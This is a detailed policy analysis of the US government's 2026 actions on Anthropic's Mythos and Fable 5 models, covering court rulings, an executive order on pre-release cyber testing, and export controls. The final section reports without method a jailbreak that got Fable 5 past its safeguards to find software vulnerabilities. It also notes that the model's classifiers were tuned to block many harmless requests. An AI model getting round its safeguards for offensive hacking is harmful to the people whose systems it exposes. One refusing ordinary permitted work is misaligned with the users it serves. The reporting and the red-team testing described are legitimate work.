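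Around the same time, the press reported that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so part of the department was using Anthropic's most powerful model while the department's leaders were in court defending their decision to exclude the company.

### Wider access for agencies, narrower for companies

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 29 that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and bring in new Anthropic models, including Mythos. One anonymous source described the effort as a way to "save face and bring em back in." Officials had invited companies to "table reads" of possible guidance that could reverse OMB's instruction that agencies not use Anthropic.

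It was unclear whether the guidance would settle the Pentagon's dispute or just bypass it. At the time, the Pentagon still had Claude in some highly sensitive systems, but under the old terms of service and without the latest updates. On the record, the White House said only that it was working with AI companies, and that talk of any policy Trump had not announced was "pure speculation."

On the same day, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos. An administration official confirmed this that night, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organizations, bringing the total to roughly 120. The administration had concerns about security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan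 to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

The White House wanted wider access for its own agencies and narrower access for everyone else. The security concern had some basis, since news had broken a week earlier that outsiders had got into the model on its first day. But the AI Action Plan had left such decisions to developers, and officials were now telling Anthropic that it should not share its model with particular customers. The reports describe this as a disagreement, not an order, and Anthropic expanded the program in June.

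### The talk turns to vetting

On May 4 the *New York Times* reported that Trump was considering an executive order on new AI models. The order would create a working group of technology executives and officials to examine oversight procedures, and one option was a formal government review of new models (Arab News, *White House considers government reviews for AI models, NYT reports*, 2026). White House officials had told executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of the plans the previous week (Bloomberg, *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports*, 2026).

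Officials had not agreed on how strong the review should be. Some wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Others wanted to make review a condition of government contracts, according to Mitchell's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026). The White House cyber office had a separate plan for the Pentagon to test models for safety before federal, state or local governments used them.

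On May 5 the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* set out the main terms:

- CAISI can evaluate models before the public gets them, and can go on testing them afterwards.
- Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.
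- Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the model is able to do when nothing holds it back.

CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It had announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, under Biden, and had since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Counting these two, it now had arrangements with five of the main developers. NIST described product improvements as voluntary and did not mention any power to delay a release.

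The next day Hassett went much further, telling Fox News that the White House was studying an order under which new models would be "released to the wild after they have been proven safe," and adding, "Just like an FDA drug." A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. A similar rule for AI would have been far stricter than anything in the March framework, even if the administration had given the job to CAISI instead of creating a new regulator.

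Wiles then seemed to pull back in a post on X. She wrote that Trump and his administration were "not in the business of picking winners and losers" on AI and cybersecurity, and promised to empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy." Mitchell took this as a sign that FDA-style approval was unlikely, and expected at least one order within two weeks. But the White House abandoned a draft later in May, and Trump did not sign an order until June 2.

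### What the courts decided

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in the California lawsuit over the designation. She found that the administration had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" that might sabotage or subvert a system.

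The Pentagon based its case on a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. By August the government had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic had a back door. Anthropic had shown, without being contradicted, that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

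Lin treated the talks over Mythos as evidence against the government. She reasoned that officials would not have been discussing the use of Anthropic's newest model in sensitive settings if they truly feared that the company would sabotage its software. She made the same point about a March 4 email, sent the day after the formal designation, in which Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

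On September 25, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defense work.

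The judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The 2018 act covers those who "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read "manipulate" as arranging or controlling something skillfully, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the act at "nefarious actors" who work through deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk by openly enforcing limits in its contract that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, sided with Henderson.

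Her warning is hard to dismiss. Anthropic had stated its two limits openly, and its policy already included them when the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance. The majority also had a reason for caution, since nobody can fully predict how a model will behave. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model, and argued that a lack of trust set Anthropic apart.

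Since the two rulings concern different statutes, both can stand for now. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not ruled by mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

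### What moved the officials

Mythos clearly caused the government's actions in April. Bessent and Powell met with the banks on the day of the announcement, and Barbaccia wrote to agencies about the model a week later. But the government could prepare for a threat and seek a useful tool without changing its policy, and the White House had already asked for such planning in the March framework.

The vetting plans of May were a real change, but the public evidence tying them to Mythos is thinner. The most direct statement from a named person came in June, when David Sacks said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "got everyone really worried," according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Statements and accounts vary in how closely they tie policy to Mythos.

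| Date in 2026 | Statement or account | Source | Link to Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 14 | Barbaccia's email to agencies | Leaked document | Direct, but about using the model |
| April 17 | White House on the Amodei meeting | On the record | Referred only to "this technology" |
| May 5 | CAISI's testing agreements | On the record | None; cited the AI Action Plan |
| May 6 | Hassett on an FDA-style process | On the record | Implied |
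| May 7 | Why officials wanted tougher rules, in Mitchell | Anonymous | Direct, alongside fear of cyberattacks before the midterms |
| June | Sacks on Amodei's visit | On the record | Direct |

Hassett spoke of "future AIs that also could potentially create vulnerabilities." The "also" implies that an existing model already did, and Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) made the link to Mythos explicit. The anonymous accounts support this link, but people who speak anonymously about a policy fight usually want to influence it. The White House may also have had another motive. An AI industry source told Mitchell that talk of vetting had made Democrats more willing to negotiate over the March framework, which would have been useful to the White House whatever it thought of Mythos.

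CAISI's agreements are the weakest evidence for Mythos as a cause. In July 2025, the administration had given CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models, and four weeks is a short time to negotiate with three large companies from scratch. Mythos may have sped up the agreements, but CAISI would probably have wanted them anyway.

Sacks had also left his post as the president's AI adviser in March, though he still co-led a council of outside advisers. He had helped prepare the March framework and liked to mock AI "doomers," so supporters of vetting may have met less resistance inside the White House after he left. That would help explain why they had made progress by May, but not why they wanted vetting in the first place.

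Rival models probably mattered more. OpenAI released its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. By the end of that month, GPT-5.5 had come close to Mythos in the British tests. The White House had also just accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an "industrial scale" through distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Officials could deal with the danger by talking to Amodei while Anthropic was the only company with such a model, but once OpenAI had one too, they needed a policy that covered every developer. The plans reported in May applied to all of them.

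The quarrel with the Pentagon also shows that the administration was willing to put heavy pressure on an AI company before Mythos, so the announcement does not fully explain its shift from a hands-off approach to intervention. Six weeks earlier, Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply its model on the government's terms because he wanted to remove a developer's limits on how the military could use AI. Mythos gave the administration a different reason to intervene, and the officials discussing vetting in May wanted to check models before anyone else could use them.

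## What does the June 2 executive order do?

On May 20 the White House invited leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), an essay by two law professors.

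Trump signed a nearly identical text, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The order directs agencies to strengthen the government's cyber defenses and design a voluntary process for testing the AI models most capable of hacking before their developers release them.

### The draft of May 21

The May draft soon leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduced it in full. Under it, developers could have given the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, the organizations that get a new model before everyone else. Participation was voluntary, and officials had already added a clause saying the process should not be read as mandatory licensing.

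Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the draft. He said that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he added, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had made a similar case to him. Sacks had taken part in a review of the order that week, and White House officials thought he supported it, but on Wednesday night he began to raise concerns. On Thursday morning, according to a senior White House official quoted in Politico's *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026), he called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it."

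Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that federal review would slow them down. He also feared that a voluntary process would one day become mandatory. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that Sacks saw a risk of "de facto licensing," in which review is legally voluntary but developers wait for government approval in practice.

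Earlier in May, Sacks had said on his podcast that concerns about Mythos were legitimate. But according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*, he thought that government approvals before release were "solving a problem that didn't really exist," because Anthropic and other companies were already keeping such models from the public. Anthropic was withholding Mythos, but only by its own choice.

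Sacks may not have been the only reason for the delay. *The Washington Post* reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called Trump to object. Musk said this was false and that he had spoken to Trump only after the decision, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. People familiar with the planning told Cai and colleagues that the delay was partly because several chief executives could not attend. One source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that Trump "just hates regulation."

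The industry was not united against the draft. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favored voluntary vetting. Other companies objected mainly to the length of the 90-day period, which industry officials had asked the White House to cut to 14 days. An industry source told Axios that it was unclear whether developers could share a model with allied governments for testing during the 90 days. This mattered because the fullest outside test of Mythos so far had been British.

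Trump was also under pressure from supporters who wanted stricter rules. That week his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 others urged him to require testing and approval of powerful models before release. A poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, found that 79% favored government testing.

### What changed by June 2

Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told officials that their models would keep getting more powerful, so the White House could not put it off forever. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday, June 1, with Sacks on the phone. Trump approved a 30-day version that night.

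A line-by-line comparison of the draft and the final order shows very few other changes. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences. The final order cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30, and it requires agencies to consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead of the NIST director alone.

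Some accounts of the negotiations seem to give Sacks too much credit. In Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, a source said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had pushed for the language against mandatory licensing, and that Sacks had kept the process voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory. Sacks may have won those points earlier, but the draft he helped to stop already included both.

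Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases," according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Sean Cooksey, a BGR lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, said Sacks had perhaps "won the battle of delaying the executive order, but he lost the war."

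The dates for Mythos suggest that the cut mattered more than Cooksey allowed. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on February 24, and the company announced access for its Glasswing partners 42 days later, on April 7. A 30-day review could have fitted into that gap. A full 90-day review starting on February 24 would have held the partners back by almost seven weeks. (Even 30 days might have been tight. Anthropic was already testing the model with a few customers by March 26, exactly 30 days after its staff got it.)

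### Federal defenses and software flaws

Most of the order's deadlines concern the government's own computers. In section 2 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave officials 30 days, until July 2, to prioritize the defense of military and national-security systems.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, had the same deadline for civilian systems. It had to issue binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must follow. It also had to help states and operators of critical infrastructure get better security tools, including access to the most capable AI models "where appropriate." The order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. These organizations were unlikely to get a place in Project Glasswing on their own.

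The order gave the Treasury until July 2 to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that wanted to join. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, check that reported flaws were real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. This was a sensible response to what Glasswing had shown. Open-source maintainers were already falling behind on patches, so finding more flaws faster would not have made anyone safer without more help fixing them. In July the government launched Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate this kind of work.

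The reason for putting the Treasury in charge was less clear, since CISA and NIST usually lead on software flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggested that the choice might reflect Bessent's large role in the response to Mythos. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested clearinghouse money in its 2027 budget. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of models and cyber threats could attract attackers.

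Companies had legal worries too. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that a court might later order a company to hand over what it had told the clearinghouse. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but when Trump signed the order, that law was due to expire on September 30.

In Section 4, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, wire fraud and identity fraud. He created no new offenses, and an executive order could not have done so.

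### How models come under review

Section 3 contains the part Trump and Sacks had argued about. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to do two things.

They had to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking, and set a threshold on it. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials. "Determination" could mean only where the threshold lies, but Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) took it to give the NSA the final say on individual models as well.

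The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could do the following:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The 30 days in the second item end when the developer first shares the model with outside partners. Much of the press described them as ending at public release, which comes later. If April 7 counts as the release to partners, the government would have had access to Mythos Preview from March 8 at the earliest. Anthropic did not plan a public release, so that date would have been irrelevant.

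Choosing the NSA settled a dispute within the government. The Commerce Department had wanted to keep leading the testing through CAISI, while the intelligence agencies wanted to lead it themselves. Kahn noted that CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to classified information or the most advanced cyber expertise, which gave the government a practical reason to choose the NSA. But the NSA works in secret, and its criteria will not go through the public comment process that usually accompanies federal standards. Ropes & Gray thought foreign developers might be reluctant to give their models to an American spy agency. The order does not mention CAISI by name and makes NIST, CAISI's parent body, one of several offices to consult.

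Only hacking ability counts toward the threshold, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered. This narrow scope is some of the better evidence that the order was a response to Mythos, though the text names no model or company. Sacks made the link publicly on the day Trump signed, in a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. He wrote that participants in the discussions had agreed the order should apply only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities," and gave Mythos as his example. A small update, such as from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, would not count.

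The order contains none of that. A model could cross a fixed threshold through a small update, and outsiders cannot read the rules that determine whether the NSA would then treat it as covered.

### One model, step by step

Suppose a developer has a working version of a new model on September 1, 2026, and wants to share it with outside partners on October 15. If the developer takes part, the process in section 3 could run as follows.

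| Date | Step | Voluntary? | Secret? | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1 | The developer asks whether its model is covered | Yes | The benchmark is classified | How long does the government have to answer? |
| September 8 | The NSA director decides that it is | The developer has no vote | Officials share assessments "as appropriate" | Can the developer see the threshold or contest the result? |
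| September 15 | The government gets access for 30 days | Yes | Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms apply | What happens if testers find a serious danger? |
| By October 15 | Officials and the developer choose partners | Yes | No duty to publish the names | Who decides if they disagree? |
| October 15 | Partners get the model | Developer's decision | No rule stated | Can officials ask for more time? |
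| December 1 | The developer releases it to the public | Developer's decision | No | Should officials expect a say by now? |

Most importantly, the order gives government testers no power to block a model's release or extend the 30 days. If they found on September 30 that the model could break into bank networks, they could warn the developer, but the developer could still release it. The order also contains no procedure for clearing a model, so a developer whose model passed would have no approval to show its customers.

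The process fits a release like that of Mythos, which went to selected partners first. It fits less well if a developer wants to go straight to the public, because the 30-day period comes before a release to partners. The order sets no minimum period between the partners' access and general release, so a developer could, on paper, give the model to its partners and release it to everyone else a day later.

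A developer could also decline to take part. Arnold & Porter noted that the order does not address the consequences of declining, which leaves agencies room to create incentives for joining. The Congressional Research Service saw a risk that major developers might decline, leaving gaps in the government's knowledge, or that 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. The testing framework that agencies finalized in early August may answer some of these questions, but the government has not published it.

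### Comparison with the March framework

*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House fact sheet released with the order, presents the order as the next step in the March framework's policy. This is accurate for several of the order's clauses.

| Subject | March framework | June order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | No new federal rulemaking body | Existing agencies do the work | Kept |
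| Duties on frontier developers | No testing or reporting duty | None; developers choose whether to take part | Kept |
| Government expertise | Security agencies should understand frontier models and plan with developers | NSA benchmark, consultation with developers, more cyber hiring | Carried out |
| Standards | Industry-led, for AI applications in each sector | Classified government benchmark for frontier models | Different approach |
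| Unreleased models | Nothing | Up to 30 days of government access | New |
| Early users | Nothing | Government helps choose them | New |
| State AI laws | Congress should preempt burdensome ones | Nothing | Left to Congress |

Trump told the security agencies to start adding expertise with the money they had, without waiting for Congress to act on the White House's March request. Three days after the order, he signed a national-security memorandum telling the agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals," according to the Congressional Research Service.

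The last two new items go well beyond building expertise, since an agency can understand a model by testing it after release. With access before release, officials could influence what the developer does next, and by helping to choose the first users, they could influence who benefits. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but warned that this part would hand officials "a lever to pick winners and losers." The administration insisted in the fact sheet that it was "not in the business of picking winners and losers," repeating Wiles' phrase from May. It is hard to see how officials could help select companies for early access without favoring some of them at least a little.

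CIO Dive, a trade publication, called the order a "striking about-face." The Congressional Research Service thought it broadly continued the federal reliance on voluntary testing and partnerships. Both are partly right, because the order's legal method is close to that of the March framework but the government's role in a release is much larger.

### Comparison with Biden's order

The White House contrasted Trump's approach with the "top-down regulatory approach" of the Biden administration. Biden's 2023 order was compulsory, while Trump's is voluntary. Under Biden's order, developers of the largest models had to report their test results, their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and how the weights were protected. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, these requirements applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing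 operations. Developers could work out whether a model exceeded that threshold, which they cannot do with a classified benchmark.

In other ways Biden's reporting rule was less intrusive than the June order. It gave officials information about a model, while the June order lets them use the model itself before anyone else outside the company and gives them a part in choosing customers.

Biden's 2023 order also covered more kinds of danger, including biological weapons and models that evade human control. Its definition of a dangerous model included those that enable "powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation," which fits Mythos well. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, welcomed the June order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled,"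 according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*.

### Reactions in early June

The two leading developers responded politely to the order. Anthropic called it "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI" and offered to help carry it out. OpenAI's Chris Lehane also called it an important step, but added that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions," which suggests he would prefer legislation to a secret benchmark.

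Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted to go further than the order and make reporting and monitoring mandatory, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026). His bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would require developers to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. Senator Bernie Sanders dismissed the order because it was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans."

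Free-market analysts had the opposite fear. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction," but thought the NSA director's discretion set a "dangerous precedent." He said the government could "weaponize" that discretion against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had praised the March framework, complained of "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" (quoted in Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

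Several law firms made a more careful version of Thierer's argument. Ropes & Gray wrote that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become standards that everyone has to meet, and that companies that stay out might face informal pressure. Arnold & Porter thought the standards could later appear in government contracts or regulations. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) described a possible foundation for "more substantial federal oversight" and suggested that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. If most developers followed that advice, government access before release would become normal even though nobody had required it.

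The administration replied with section 3(c), which says that nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The May draft had an identical clause, which Frazier and Rozenshtein thought was meant to answer the charge of back-door licensing. The White House also wrote on X that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models," because that would chill free speech and innovation.

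Section 3(c) limits how officials may read section 3, so an agency could not cite that section as its authority for refusing to let a company release a model. The clause does not prohibit officials from using other powers, and section 5 expressly preserves the authority that agencies already have by law. Export controls, which the government used against Anthropic's newest models later in June, are one such power. Lennett therefore went too far in writing that the text "explicitly forbids" an FDA-style system, and the fact sheet blurred the same point by leaving out the words "in this section." A future president could also change or cancel the clause, as Sacks feared.

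The clause also cannot prevent the informal pressure that most of the lawyers were worried about. A company that depends on federal contracts might agree to a "voluntary" test for fear of losing them, and Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon had given every developer a reason to take that risk seriously. In early June this was still a prediction, because the agencies had not yet designed the process and no developer had refused to join it.

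A written process could plausibly also reduce such pressure. The White House had already opposed Anthropic's plan to share Mythos with more companies, without following any published procedure. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, described acting without a written process as "opaque and essentially lawless." Frazier and Rozenshtein agreed, and argued that rejecting a mild process would make a panicked response more likely after a serious attack. Their argument is stronger for the parts of the order that outsiders can read than for the classified benchmark, which leaves a developer with little basis for challenging the NSA's decision.

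## Why were Mythos 5 and Fable 5 withdrawn in June?

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to let any foreign national use its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later. It had imposed the requirement under export-control law, which is older than the June order and independent of it.

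### How export controls work

Export controls limit what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. The main statute for civilian technology with possible military uses is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. A company may need a BIS license to export a controlled item, and it risks criminal penalties if it exports without a required license.

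Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export." For example, an American company that shows controlled chip designs to a Dutch engineer at its Texas office has exported them to the Netherlands under this rule. The rule does not apply to U.S. citizens or lawful permanent residents.

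BIS can also act without public rulemaking by sending one company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately. It had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

Export controls in AI had applied almost entirely to chips. Near the end of Biden's term, the Commerce Department wrote a rule that would have extended them to model weights, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation."

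### The launch and the letter

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Fable 5 had the highest score of any model on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, with 53.3% against 45.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

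Fable 5's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block risky cybersecurity requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and study attacks on the safeguards.

In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic test the safeguards. None of them found a "universal jailbreak," a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). No law required the government's approval for the launch, and accounts differ on whether the government gave it. A source at Anthropic said the company had received explicit approval to deploy, according to Axios'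 *AI+* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that officials knew the date and did not object.

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, reported a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon told Anthropic. Then, on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

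An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without giving details.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. He ordered Anthropic to apply for a license before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere, "until further notice," according to a Bloomberg story in the News Times (2026). The order covered the company's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed, and wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military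 intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. He did not say what evidence he had for this. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

### What the government alleged

David Sacks gave the administration's account on X the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. The government had then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware. Sacks said the jailbreak unlocked the "operability of a cyber weapon." A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

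Other officials gave different reasons. One said the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. Repairing Fable 5 could not have met that condition. It is also hard to see why this concern would lead the government to bar only foreigners from using the model.

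Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order. Multiple sources told FOX Business that the government had described the launch to Anthropic as the order's first test case. But the agencies had until August 1 to design the process the order called for, so Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow on June 9. The company had already let the government test the model under its existing arrangement with CAISI.

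The jailbreak may have triggered a decision that some officials already wanted. Citing *The Washington Post*, Herrera and Nolan reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Concern about who had access would explain why Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence and why the controls covered Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

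In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI handled such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards for Fable 5 and agreed that both were extremely strong.

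The government did not restrict any other company's models. An official told Axios that those models did not surpass the level Mythos had set, and that any model at or above it would have to go through the administration. This is some of the most direct evidence that Mythos changed policy, because the official used it as the threshold for intervention. But the government had not published such a threshold, and GPT-5.5 had come close to Mythos Preview in the British tests.

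### What Anthropic answered

Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding. In its statement on the night of June 12, it described the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws it exposed as minor and already known. Other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over narrow ones would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to every company. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything.

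Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, added that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It also disclosed something the company had left out of its first statement: in one case, Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models.

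Outside experts largely took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen the Amazon report, said the response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it.

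If the comparison tests are accurate, the Amazon report did not show that Fable 5 had given anyone access to Mythos-level hacking. The tests do not prove that the safeguards would have held against a more determined attempt. Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, and it relied on making attacks difficult and monitoring closely to limit the damage. Officials could reasonably have found that too risky for a model built on Mythos 5. But they knew about this approach before the launch, and Anthropic had told people to expect narrow jailbreaks.

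### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. By Thursday, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal.

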